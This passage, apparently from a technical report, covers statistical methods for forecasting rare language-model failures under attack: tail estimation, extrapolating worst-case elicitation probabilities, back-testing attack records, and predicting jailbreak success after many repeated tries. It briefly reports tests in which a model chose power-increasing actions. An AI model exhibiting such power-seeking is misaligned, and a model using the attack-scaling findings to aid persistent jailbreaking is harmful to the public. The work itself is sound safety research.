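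Clauset and colleagues consider the choice of a stable stretch subjective, and they tested how a wrong choice affects the estimate. They simulated 5,000 samples of 2,500 values from a distribution that follows a power law only above 100. The average estimate quickly moved away from the true exponent when they set the threshold below 100, but got worse much more slowly when they set it above 100. If a developer is unsure, a threshold that is somewhat too high is therefore safer than one that is too low, and the wider interval will at least reflect the lost precision.

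Formulas for the best k mostly rely on what happens as the sample grows without limit. Danielsson, Ergun and colleagues (2016) report that these methods do not perform well in finite samples. They propose choosing the k that minimizes the largest gap between the quantiles of the fitted power law and those of the observed scores. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance instead compares probabilities, so it gives little weight to the far end of the tail. In their simulations, methods designed for finite samples usually performed better. On lognormal data, any such method can still only find the best-fitting power law.

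### What small-sample studies found

Clauset and colleagues suggest 50 observations as a rule of thumb for a reliable estimate, and say that this gives an exponent accurate to about 1%. That 1% is the bias, the error of the average estimate over many samples. An estimate from a single sample of 50 has a standard error of 14% of ξ, so a developer with one data set should not expect accuracy close to 1%.

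Economists have studied the problem with exchange rates, where there may be only a few hundred weekly returns. Huisman, Koedijk, Kool and Palm proposed a correction in *Tail index estimates in small samples* (2001). They observed that the bias of the Hill estimate grows almost linearly with k, up to perhaps half the sample. They calculate the estimate for every k in that range, fit a straight line through the results and take its value at k = 0, where the bias should vanish. The fit gives more weight to estimates with a large k, because they are less noisy.

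*The tail fatness of FX returns reconsidered* (Palm, Huisman and colleagues, 2002), by the same four researchers, applies the method to weekly returns for 16 currencies from January 1979 to April 1996, about 900 per currency. For the German mark against the US dollar, they estimated α at 5.3 with a standard error of 0.5, whereas two earlier studies had found about 3.4 and 3.2. A level exceeded 1,000 times less often than a given threshold would be 3.7 times that threshold with an α of 5.3 and 7.6 times with an α of 3.4. The researchers conclude that earlier work overstated how heavy these tails are, though they allow that the different sample periods may explain part of the gap.

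Their correction is accurate only if the average Hill estimate changes roughly linearly with k. In the lognormal example, the average falls from 0.71 to 0.63 as k drops from 250 to 125. A line through these two points reaches 0.54 at k = 0, but the actual average falls to 0.44 by k = 5, so the correction removes some of the bias but leaves much of it.

For other distributions the bias has the opposite sign, which is more dangerous because it makes the tail look thinner than it is. *Levy-stable distributions revisited* simulated samples of 10,000 from Lévy-stable distributions, which have power-law tails when α is below 2. The Hill estimator considerably overestimated α when the true value was close to 2. *On Adaptive Tail Index Estimation for Financial Return Models* found that the direction of the bias depends on how heavy the tail is. Its simulations suggest that standard applications may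 have overstated the risk of assets with fairly thin tails and understated the risk of those with heavy ones.

Németh and Zempléni (2017) report in *Regression estimator for the tail index* that even recent refinements of the Hill estimator do not get close to the true value at realistic sample sizes when the tail is very heavy (ξ above 1). A developer therefore cannot assume that small-sample bias will overstate the risk. To find the direction of the bias for their data, they could simulate samples of the same size from several plausible tails and run the whole procedure on each.

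### How far the estimate can reach

The error in a forecast level grows with the distance of the extrapolation. If the power law is exact, the standard error of the logarithm of the level is about ξ ln(d)/√k, where d is again how many times rarer the level is than the threshold. For 25 scores and an estimated ξ of 0.5, the simple normal interval gives:

| Times rarer than the threshold | Estimated level, in multiples of the threshold | 95% interval |
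|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.0 to 5.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 4 to 25 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 8 to 122 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 67 to 15,000 |

Estimating the level 1,000 times rarer to within a factor of two requires at least k = 96 independent exceedances, because the margin 1.96 × 0.5 × ln(1,000)/√k must be no larger than ln 2. A generalized Pareto fit, which doesn't assume a power law, would need about 350. Neither number allows for bias.

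The same calculation gives a margin of error for the forecast for the invented record. The generalized Pareto fit to the 1,000 accounts above 10 gave a one-in-a-million level of about 880. If all 1,000 scores were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 490 to 1,600. Sampling error alone therefore makes the interval wide enough to include both the 1,000 from the power law and the 550 from the lognormal.

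According to *The coupling method in extreme value theory* (2019), the extrapolated level converges to the true one only if ln(d)/√k shrinks to zero as the sample grows. Because the ratio uses the logarithm of d, extrapolating to events a million times rarer instead of 1,000 times rarer doubles the error on the logarithmic scale, and offsetting that takes four times as many exceedances. *Weighted and Truncated Tail Index Estimation under Random Censoring* (2026) derives a similar rule for censored data, such as scores cut short by account bans. Random censoring usually means that the cut-off is independent of how high the score would have gone, so bans aimed at the most dangerous accounts would violate that assumption.

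The shape of the tail sets a second limit, which applies even without sampling error. Albert, Dutfoy and Girard (2017), in *Etude de l’erreur relative d’approximation des quantiles extrêmes*, studied this limit for the French electricity company EDF, which has to protect its plants against floods and storms. They considered tails with a limiting ξ of 0 and extrapolated with ξ fixed at 0. For an exponential tail, extrapolating from a level exceeded once in m observations to one exceeded once in m² is safe when m is large. For the lognormal, which falls in the strictest of their three classes, the same extrapolation is unsafe however large m is. A related study, *Extrapolation limits of extreme-value methods for return-levels estimation*, estimated how far one can extrapolate for a given tolerable error and found the range "greatly limited" for flows of the river Rhône.

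No estimator can avoid this problem. Gösgens and colleagues show this by taking an arbitrary distribution and changing it only above a level that the sample will almost certainly not reach, where they attach a power law with a very small α. The observed scores would almost certainly be the same with or without the change, so an estimator that had to allow for every such tail would have to return an α near zero for all data. Any useful interval therefore depends on the assumption that the tail does not change shape just beyond the highest score.

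### When attackers share methods

All these intervals assume that the scores are independent. If 25 accounts used five methods, with five accounts per method, and accounts using the same method scored about the same, the sample contains closer to five independent observations than 25. With five observations, the standard error of the Hill estimate rises from 0.10 to 0.22. The interval based on the gamma distribution widens to 0.24–1.54, so the level that scores exceed 1,000 times less often than the threshold could be anywhere from 5 to about 42,000 times the threshold.

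The reduction is smaller if accounts with the same method still differ in skill or persistence. For groups of m accounts whose logarithms have correlation r within each group, the effective number of observations is roughly k/(1 + (m − 1)r). With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the 25 accounts count as about eight. Unequal groups lower the effective number further. If 21 of the 25 accounts copied one method and the other four each had their own, full correlation within the group would reduce it to 1.4, because the average would mostly reflect that one method.

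Carl and colleagues derive the equivalent correction for generalized Pareto fits to time series. The variance of ξ is (1 + ξ)²/k multiplied by a factor that measures how often exceedances occur together. The factor is 1 for independent data and 5 if exceedances always arrive in groups of five. They estimate this factor from how much the number of exceedances varies between blocks of time. A developer could use daily counts, but a jailbreak that spreads over several months would need longer blocks than most records can provide.

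In the invented record, clusters of five would reduce the 1,000 accounts above 10 to about 200 effective observations. The interval for the one-in-a-million level would then widen to about 230 to 3,300. A developer who did not look for shared methods would report 490 to 1,600, and the fit would not show that this interval was too narrow.

Keeping only the highest score for each method is a simple remedy, but the fit then describes only how strong the methods are. A forecast about attackers would also need an estimate of how many people will use each method.

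### Better intervals, and their limits

An interval of ±1.96 standard errors around the estimate works poorly for rare levels. For 25 scores with a ξ of 0.5 and a scale that matches a power law, the generalized Pareto fit gives an interval of −51 to 114 times the threshold for the level exceeded 1,000 times less often than the threshold. A negative level is impossible, and the upper end is far too low.

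A *profile likelihood* avoids both faults. For each candidate level, the analyst finds the values of ξ and σ that fit the data best while producing exactly that level. The 95% interval contains the levels whose best log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the overall maximum. If the 25 scores are spaced as a power law with ξ = 0.5 predicts, this interval runs from about 7 to at least 2,000 times the threshold. The long upper side reflects how little evidence the data contain against high levels.

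The *bootstrap* draws new samples of 25 from the 25 observed scores, with replacement, and repeats the estimate for each. It needs no formula, but about 36% of the new samples omit the highest score and none contains anything higher, so the resulting interval tends to be too short at the upper end. Simulating new samples from the fitted curve solves this problem but assumes that the curve is right. When accounts share methods, the analyst should draw whole groups instead of single accounts. With only five groups, there are just 126 different samples, so the bootstrap again provides little information about the tail.

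### Letting a prior decide the tail

A Bayesian analysis adds a *prior*, a distribution that describes which values of ξ are plausible before the analyst sees the data. The main reason to add one is that 25 scores alone can't rule out values of ξ that few people would believe, such as −0.09 or 1.09. *Bayesian Inference for Non-Parametric Extreme Value Theory* (2022) argues that reliable prior knowledge about a quantile can reduce the number of observations needed to estimate it. A developer with a year of records from an earlier model knows something about the tail, and would waste data by leaving that knowledge out.

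The prior can easily outweigh the data. Suppose one analyst's prior for ξ has a mean of 0.2 and another's has a mean of 0.6, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both then obtain a generalized Pareto estimate of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.3. Weighting each source by the inverse of its variance gives the prior 90% of the weight, so the first analyst estimates ξ at 0.23 and the second at 0.59. If both extrapolate with a power law, the level exceeded 1,000 times less often than the threshold is 5 times the threshold for the first analyst and 59 times for the second. Each would report a fairly narrow interval for ξ, yet the twelvefold gap would come almost entirely from their priors.

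Such disagreements fade in large samples. Carl and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the prior, the posterior concentrates around the true parameters as the number of exceedances grows. They also show that treating dependent data as independent in a Bayesian analysis gives intervals with the wrong coverage, even in large samples. A developer with 25 exceedances from attacks that share methods could have both too little data to outweigh the prior and intervals with the wrong coverage.

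Pooling several data sets is a more transparent way to use outside information. *Optimal pooling and distributed inference for the tail index and extreme quantiles* (2021) combines estimates from separate samples and describes a test of whether the samples share the same extreme quantiles. Pooling data from five models, with 25 independent exceedances each and a common ξ of 0.5, would reduce the standard error of the Hill estimate from 0.10 to 0.045. The gain would be much smaller if the same attackers had targeted all five models, and a test on samples of 25 would often miss real differences between the models.

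A prior is easiest to defend when it excludes only values that independent evidence makes implausible. Hydrologists can justify such a prior by the size of a river basin or the amount of water the air can hold, but nobody has found a comparable physical limit on an attacker's capability. A prior that rules out a heavy tail would therefore assume much of what a safety case is supposed to show. A developer who uses such a prior should also report the forecast under at least one prior that allows a heavy tail, and the profile-likelihood interval, which uses no prior. If the conclusion holds only under the prior that rules out a heavy tail, the attack records have contributed little to it.

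## Checking forecasts of rare model failures against larger samples

Researchers can test an extrapolation by fitting it to a small part of a large sample, forecasting the highest values in the rest, and comparing the forecast with the actual values. For language models, they have done this with samples of inputs rather than attackers. Most forecasts came within a factor of ten, but the method can fail badly when the larger sample contains a kind of input that the smaller one lacks.

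### A line through the ten highest scores

In the most direct test, Jones and colleagues forecast the highest elicitation probability in a large set of inputs from a much smaller set. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural, and ψ (the Greek letter psi) rises with p. It is −2.63 when p is one in a million, −1.53 when p is 1% and 0.37 when p is 50%. Because ψ can take any value, an analyst can extend a line on this scale as far as necessary and still convert it back into probabilities between 0 and 1.

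The method assumes that the logarithm of the survival function falls in a straight line over the highest scores:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here a is negative, and the linear form amounts to a generalized Pareto tail on the ψ scale with the tail index ξ fixed at 0. Jones and colleagues fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the small set. They then set S to 1/n to find the score that one input in n exceeds, −(log n + b)/a, and use it as their forecast for the worst of n inputs.

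In a made-up example, one input in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. Along the fitted line, −log p shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in the number of inputs. Here −log₁₀ p falls from 6 to 4, a factor of 2/3, so the line gives 2.67 for one input in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000.

| One input in | Probability from a line in ψ | Probability from a line in log p |
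|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 100% |
| 1 million | 6.5% | impossible (above 100%) |

With ten scores, even the most efficient estimate of the slope has a standard error of about a third. If the analyst knew the one-in-1,000 level exactly, the 95% interval for the one-in-100,000 level would still run from about 0.1% to 9%.

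The theoretical case for a straight line is fairly weak. The limit theorem for maxima allows three kinds of tail, and Jones and colleagues chose the one with ξ = 0 partly by analogy. When developers train a language model with more computing power, the logarithm of its average error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing power. Searching more inputs for the worst one is also a kind of optimization, so the worst elicitation probability might follow a similar line. The line also implies that the worst probability approaches 100% as the number of inputs grows, so the forecast would eventually pass 5% even if a safeguard kept every input below that level.

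### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main test, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A language model without refusal training wrote 100,000 questions on each, and the researchers removed questions that contained the key part of the answer. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. The small sets contained 100 to 1,000 questions, and the large sets, which stood in for deployment, contained 10,000 to 90,000.

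The researchers split the 100,000 questions into as many non-overlapping pairs of sets as possible. This gives nine pairs when the two sets contain 100 and 10,000 questions, but only one when they contain 1,000 and 90,000. To save computing time, the researchers mostly defined the elicitation probability as the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling any answers.

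The researchers compared the line with an alternative they call "log-normal". The name can mislead, because the method assumes that −log p is lognormal, or equivalently that ψ is normal. It makes no assumption about whether attack scores, such as the number of harmful answers per account, are lognormal. The log-normal method also uses the mean and standard deviation of all the scores, while the line uses only the top ten. If the line forecasts better, the reason could therefore be its shape or its focus on the tail.

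The table gives the average size of the error in powers of ten, with the matching factor in brackets.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | "Log-normal" rival |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among n inputs | 1.7 (47) | 2.4 (235) |
| Share of inputs above a level too rare for the small set | 0.8 (6) | 3.7 (4,500) |
| Chance that n inputs, with one answer each, produce the harmful sentence | 1.3 (19) | 2.5 (330) |

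The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the truth in 72% of cases. Jones and colleagues report 86% for forecasts from 900 inputs to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten. If this average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Many of these misses may not matter in practice, because some of the probabilities were as low as 10^−40. Forecasting 10^−25 when the truth is 10^−30 is an error of five powers of ten, but either number means that the sentence will never appear.

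The share of inputs above a given level is the forecast closest to what a developer wants to learn from attack records, such as the share of accounts that would score above 1,000. The rival method did much worse on this forecast than on the highest probability. This is because the tail of a normal distribution falls so steeply that a moderate error in the level becomes a very large error in how often inputs exceed it.

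When Jones and colleagues forecast the worst of 10,000 inputs from a sample of 100, the line and the rival method were about equally accurate, with average errors of 2.15 and 2.10 powers of ten. Raising the sample to 1,000 inputs cut the line's error to 1.29, but the rival's only to 2.03.

Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake. The line underestimated in 34% of cases and the rival in 72%. The line forecasts a return level, which the highest of n inputs exceeds about 63% of the time even when the forecast is exactly right. The rival forecasts the average of the highest score, which the highest score exceeds about 43% of the time. Jones and colleagues say that an unbiased method would underestimate half the time, which is not quite the right standard for either method. Measured against the correct rates, the line was biased upwards and the rival downwards, each by about 29 percentage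 points.

In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per question from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a key word. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among up to 10,000 questions. The average error was 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the highest probability would be the same as in the small set gave an error of a factor of about three. They correctly forecast 75% of the cases in which the highest probability was below 50% in the small set but above 50% in the large one.

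In another experiment, the line was more accurate than its rival on one measure but slightly less accurate on a second. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of instructions, each assigning it a role such as sales assistant. The model then chose between an acceptable action and one that, for example, increased its own power. For single questions, the line's forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the rival. When the researchers combined ten questions into one score, the line's error was 0.07 and the rival's was 0.06.

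All of these tests were easier than forecasting attacks on a deployed model. The simulated attackers did not adapt, the small and large sets came from the same distribution, and the large sets were at most 1,000 times the size of the small ones. Jones and colleagues estimated the total risk for 500,000 inputs, but they drew repeatedly from the same 100,000, which could not add any worse inputs. They expect the method to work for billions of queries because the line needs to go only slightly further on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 inputs to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation, which nobody can check without an enormous sample.

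### Where the errors come from

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain the line's forecast error by splitting it into a rank term, a curvature term and an occupancy term. Their explanation appears in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, a revised version of their paper on predictable failures.

The rank term arises because the analyst doesn't know exactly how rare the ten highest scores are. The method assumes that one input in 1,001 exceeds the highest of 1,000 scores and that ten in 1,001 exceed the tenth-highest, a tenfold difference. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the difference is about 17-fold, mainly because the highest score tends to be rarer than the method assumes. The line therefore climbs too quickly, and the forecasts tend to be too high.

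This bias exists even if the tail is perfectly straight, and it grows as the forecast extrapolates further. An earlier version of the paper by Schwarzer and Niekum gives its average size for a line through ten scores. The average forecast equals the true level for a deployment about four times as large as the real one for a tenfold extrapolation, about eight times as large for a hundredfold extrapolation, and about 17 times as large for a thousandfold extrapolation. In the made-up example, the average forecast for one input in 100,000 would be about 6% instead of 1.7%. Jones and colleagues also noticed that their overestimates grew as they extrapolated further. Better estimates of how rare the top scores are can remove the average bias, but the random error remains.

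The curvature term appears when the tail is not straight on the chosen scale. The forecast is too high if scores rise more slowly than the line as inputs become rarer, and too low if they rise faster. Using more than ten scores or lowering the threshold can increase this bias. A generalized Pareto fit can follow some of the curvature if its shape suits the data.

The occupancy term concerns inputs that are missing from the small set altogether. Suppose that one input in 10,000 belongs to a group with much higher scores than the rest, and that a developer tests 1,000 inputs before a deployment of 90,000. The chance that the test contains no member of the group while the deployment contains at least one is

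0.9999^1,000 × (1 − 0.9999^90,000) ≈ 90%

When this happens, the test scores are the same as they would have been if the group did not exist. Power law, lognormal and generalized Pareto fits all use these scores, which contain no information about how dangerous the missing group is, so a better curve cannot fix the forecast. Apart from the usual errors, the forecast will be too low by the gap between the highest score in the group and the highest score among all other inputs. Correcting it by its average past error doesn't work either, because two test sets with nearly identical scores can be followed by very different deployments.

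A larger test helps only if it is much larger. The developer would need about 30,000 inputs for a 95% chance of including at least one member of the group. That one input could then change the slope of the whole line, so forecasts from samples of this size may vary widely. The test would need at least 100,000 inputs for the ten highest scores to come from the group. It usually takes less testing to search deliberately for unusual kinds of input and estimate their tail separately. The same arithmetic applies to rare groups of human attackers.

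### Different scores, different tails

Tests on WildChat, the public collection of conversations, show how much the shape of the tail can vary. Schwarzer and Niekum measured the probability that a model's reply to a prompt marked as toxic begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. They picked that case to illustrate a large error, but the underestimate was even larger for eight of the 40 prompt sets in the experiment.

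The earlier version of the paper used one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to score WildChat conversations in five ways. It fitted the line to the top ten of 5,000 scores and forecast the highest of 50,000. In the table, one unit is the rise in score as inputs become about 2.7 times rarer, and a positive error means the forecast was too high.

| Score | Average error |
|---|---|
| Toxicity rating | 2.46 |
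| Length of the reply | 1.85 |
| Average improbability of each word fragment in the reply | 0.83 |
| Probability that the reply begins with an offensive word | 0.35 |
| Total improbability of the reply | −0.66 |

For a perfectly straight tail, the rank term alone would give an error of 0.79. Schwarzer and Niekum think toxicity and length have larger errors because these scores approach a ceiling. Scores in the small set stay below the ceiling, so the line continues straight through the ceiling. Total improbability has a negative error, but individual forecasts of it varied widely.

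The forecast for the offensive-word score was slightly too high on average with 5,000 prompts, but too low in the revised paper, which used smaller sets of prompts and selected them differently. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that overestimated one risk will also overestimate another, or even the same risk in a different sample.

Since no forecaster can learn about inputs it has not seen, Schwarzer and Niekum tried changing the model instead. They gave a small model a password and told it never to reveal it. Most test prompts were ordinary attempts to extract the password, but about 0.3% were much stronger attacks from an optimization program, so the small set usually contained none of these and the large set nearly always contained some. They then trained the model to make the forecast more accurate, allowing only changes that also lowered the model's risk.

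On passwords not used in training, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60. Training the model directly against leaks, or correcting the forecasts afterwards, reduced the error by a factor of less than six. In the earlier version, the error fell by a factor of only about 1.4 in three runs with an 8-billion-parameter model.

Without the restriction to safer changes, training can make the forecast accurate while making the model worse. In one such run, the forecast for the worst prompt rose from 35% to about 98%, while the true probability rose from 93% to about 98%. The training prompts also included the rare, strong attacks. This kind of training can make a known weakness easier to forecast, but there is no reason to expect it to help with a kind of attack the developer has never seen.

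### Measuring small probabilities with fewer samples

A forecast from the highest elicitation probabilities also depends on measuring them accurately. Suppose 1,000 inputs all have an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and the developer samples 100 answers to each. About 90 inputs will produce one harmful answer by chance, and about five will produce two or more. The ten highest estimates will be 1% or 2%, 10 to 20 times the true value. Sampling the top inputs again would expose the error, but measuring probabilities far below 0.1% would take many thousands of answers per input.

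*Importance sampling* reduces the number of answers needed. Angell and colleagues draw answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one. In an ideal case, the real model gives harmful answers one time in 10,000, the altered one gives them half the time, and each harmful answer has a weight of 1/5,000. If 250 of 500 answers are harmful, the estimate is 250/5,000 divided by 500, or one in 10,000. A developer who drew 500 answers from the real model instead would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

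In experiments, the method produced estimates that matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison used 10,000 plain samples per question, too few to check probabilities well below one in 10,000. Some of the estimates are far smaller, including one of five in a trillion. The method can also miss harmful answers that the altered model rarely gives, and it requires access to the model's internal parameters, which developers have for their own models but outside researchers usually lack.

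Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to forecast the risk from inputs they had left out. They had 7,725 inputs, made up of 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful questions, and used a random 30% as the test set. If F(τ) is the share of test inputs with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new inputs exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. They took F directly from the test inputs without fitting a tail. The forecasts agreed well with results on the other 70%.

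This was a much easier task than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. The set to forecast was only 2.3 times as large as the test set. Without a fitted tail, the method gives a chance of zero for any level above the highest test value. The random split also put rewordings of the same question in both sets. With 25 rewordings, the chance that a given question had none in the test set was about one in 7,500, so almost every input in the forecast set was a new wording of a question the researchers had already tested. Splitting by question would show whether the forecasts work for new questions.

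Other methods can study rarer outputs. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts techniques from statistical physics. The method repeatedly cuts a text at some point, has the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours unusual texts. It then corrects for that preference, much as importance sampling does. According to the paper's lay summary, 8 million generated texts were enough to study properties that occur about once in a hundred trillion samples. Plain sampling would need more than ten million times as many texts to find one such case.

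The experiments used a tiny model trained on children's stories, and the rare events were texts that were unusually hard to read, unusually probable, or unusually improbable. Whether the method works as well for harmful answers from a large model is still unknown. Dorman and colleagues suggest using it for accurate estimates on a few prompts, then extrapolating to many prompts with the method of Jones and colleagues.

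Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged and shift their sampling budget towards partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. All of these methods make the scores of known inputs more accurate, but they do not add inputs that are missing from the sample, so the occupancy problem remains.

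### A back-test for attack records

A developer can *back-test* its own forecasts, as Jones and colleagues did with theirs. It fits the tail to a small part of the record, forecasts the rest and counts the underestimates.

1. Link accounts that belong to the same attacker, and keep attackers who copied the same method together in every split.
2. Choose the threshold rule and the curves to compare before looking at any results.
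3. Divide the attackers at random into ten blocks. In each block, fit the tail to a tenth of the attackers and hide the other nine tenths.
4. Forecast the highest hidden score. If there are n hidden attackers, use the level that one attacker in 1.44n exceeds, because the highest of n scores has an even chance of passing it.
5. Record whether each forecast was too low, and by what factor.
6. Do the same for a simple rival that takes the highest score in the fitted part as the forecast.

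If the 100,000 accounts in the invented record belonged to 100,000 independent attackers, each block would have 1,000 attackers for the fit and 9,000 hidden ones. About ten of the 1,000 would score above 10. With a power law and a tail exponent of 2, the forecast for the highest hidden score would be about 114, but sampling error in the exponent would often move it to 50 or 250. The highest hidden score would also vary, falling between about 55 and 420 in nine blocks out of ten, so a single good or bad forecast would be weak evidence of how well the method works.

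Even ten blocks are only enough to detect a large bias. A method that underestimates half the time on average would still underestimate eight or more blocks out of ten about 5% of the time. A cautious forecast, which the highest score should exceed only one time in 20, is even harder to check. If none of the ten blocks exceeded it, the true rate could still be as high as 26%.

Repeating the random split hundreds of times would give the analyst a steadier average, but not hundreds of independent tests. The account with the record score of 290 would be hidden in 90% of the splits, so most of the forecasts would be tested against the same attacker's score. Schwarzer and Niekum describe a better way to get more from one split. The second-highest of 90,000 hidden scores is about as high as the highest of 45,000, and the tenth-highest is about as high as the highest of 9,000. The analyst can therefore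 use one hidden set to measure how the error changes with the length of the forecast, although these checks are not independent either.

The average factor by which forecasts miss weights overestimates and underestimates equally. A developer who cares more about underestimates can penalize them more. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers a scoring rule with an adjustable asymmetry for this purpose, designed for outputs with probabilities between about one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The developer should set the asymmetry before comparing methods, since a different setting could change which one scores best.

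A random split gives both parts the same mix of attackers and methods, so it cannot test whether the tail changes over time. To test that, the developer should also fit the tail to data from the first week of the month and forecast the other weeks. If this forecast is much worse than those from random splits of similar size, attackers or safeguards have probably changed, and a better tail fit would not help.

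A back-test can also only test forecasts at levels the record reaches. The ten-block version tests forecasts of roughly the one-in-10,000 level, but a forecast for the next million attackers involves the one-in-a-million level, where the tail may have a different shape. If one attacker in a million belonged to a far more capable group, a record of 100,000 attackers would have about a 90% chance of containing none of them, and no split of that record would then include the group.

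## Predicting the success of many repeated attempts

Some attackers are dangerous mainly because they are persistent. They can send a model the same harmful request thousands of times and need only one usable answer. A developer who has tried each request 100 times may want to know what would happen after 10,000 tries. That depends on the requests the model almost never answers, and the developer can learn little about those from 100 tries.

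The *success rate after N attempts* is the share of harmful requests that a model answers at least once in N independent tries per request. A given request has the same chance p of success on every try, whatever happened before, so all N tries fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The success rate is therefore 1 minus the average of (1 − p)^N over all requests.

### Why the hardest requests matter most

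Suppose a test set contains three requests, which the model answers with probabilities of 1/10, 1/1,000 and 1/100,000 per try. After 100 tries at each, the model has almost certainly answered the first, and the chance that it has answered is 9.5% for the second and 0.1% for the third. After 10,000 tries, it has almost certainly answered the second too, and the chance for the third has risen to 9.5%. As a rough rule, the requests still unanswered after N tries are those with a success probability below 1/N. The success rate after many tries therefore depends on the lower tail of the probabilities, close to zero, whereas a forecast of the most dangerous input depends on the upper tail.

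Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the average failure rate can fall as a power law even though the failure rate of each request falls exponentially with N. If the share of requests with a success probability below x is proportional to x^a for small x, the average failure rate falls as N^(−a). They also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law in the average implies a power law in the lower tail of success probabilities. Their data included 159 harmful requests put to several well-known models. For one of these, Llama 3 8B, the average fell faster than any power law because the model had answered every request within the permitted number of tries and so had no tail of very hard requests.

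### The Beta model

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, built a forecasting method called SABER on this idea. They assume that success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. Near zero, the share of requests below x is proportional to x^a, so a smaller a means more very hard requests. Averaging (1 − p)^N over this distribution gives

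failure rate after N = Γ(a + b)Γ(b + N) / [Γ(b)Γ(a + b + N)] ≈ C·N^(−a)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers, and C is Γ(a + b)/Γ(b). Making ten times as many tries halves the share of unanswered requests when a is 0.3 and divides it by ten when a is 1. Feng and colleagues say at one point that risk grows quickly when a is small, but their formula implies that it grows slowly.

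To estimate a and b, the analyst tries each request n times and finds the values that make the observed numbers of successes most probable. A request with no successes then counts as hard, but not as impossible. The most accurate version of SABER starts from the measured failure rate after n tries and uses only a:

failure rate after N ≈ failure rate after n × (n/N)^a

Suppose a model has answered 60% of requests after 100 tries each, and the fitted a is 0.3. The forecast failure rate after 10,000 tries is 40% × (100/10,000)^0.3, or about 10%, so the success rate is about 90%. The result is fairly sensitive to a: the success rate would be 84% if a were 0.2 and 94% if it were 0.4.

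The formula also assumes that the model would eventually answer every request. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which some requests have a success probability of exactly zero. If that were true of 10% of the requests in the example and *a* were still 0.3 for the rest, the success rate after 10,000 tries would be about 82%.

Without any assumption about the lower tail, the data rule out very little. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) gives bounds that use only the failure rate after n tries. In the example, these bounds allow any success rate from 60% to very nearly 100%. The rate would stay at 60% if the unanswered requests were all impossible, and it would approach 100% if every request were equally hard. The full record of successes per request narrows this range, but the 90% figure still comes partly from the Beta curve.

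An older method plots the success rate against N on logarithmic axes and extends a straight line. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) found that this method often forecast success rates above 100%. The plotted points all come from the same tries, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The line can also fit a temporary trend that ends once the model has answered the easier requests. Fitting a Beta distribution to the counts, as Kazdan and colleagues did before SABER, avoids the problems of dependence and uneven noise but can still fit a temporary trend.

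### Forecasting 1,000 tries from 100

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests with three automated attackers, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two automated judges. For each of the 12 combinations, they collected 10,000 tries per request and used 100 of them, drawn at random, to forecast the success rate after 1,000 tries.

SABER's forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. The abstract gives these averages, and they match the 12 individual errors in the results. The introduction gives 1.25 points for SABER, which appears to be a mistake. The discussion of a chart gives 1.8 points for SABER and 9.4 for the baseline on the same extrapolation.

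The rival method was weak because it treated each request's observed success rate as the true one, so a request that failed 100 times was predicted never to succeed. Beating it by a wide margin shows that a forecast has to allow for hard requests, but not that the Beta distribution describes them correctly. The Beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test in nine of the 12 combinations, which is only modest support with 159 requests.

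An average error in percentage points can also hide large relative errors in the failure rate. In one combination, SABER forecast a success rate of 99.71% and the true rate was 99.97%. The forecast was off by 0.26 points, but the failure rate it implied was about ten times too high. A developer may not care about that difference when the model answers nearly everything, but it matters for judging the shape of the tail. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low and two were too high, so the failure rate usually fell faster than the fitted power law.

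The tests show why the success rate on a single try is a poor guide to how well persistent attackers will do. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attacker did worse than another on the first try but overtook it by the 15th. After 1,000 tries, by one judge's count, it had answers to 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the other. The fitted values of a were 0.37 and 0.16, respectively.

### A lognormal alternative

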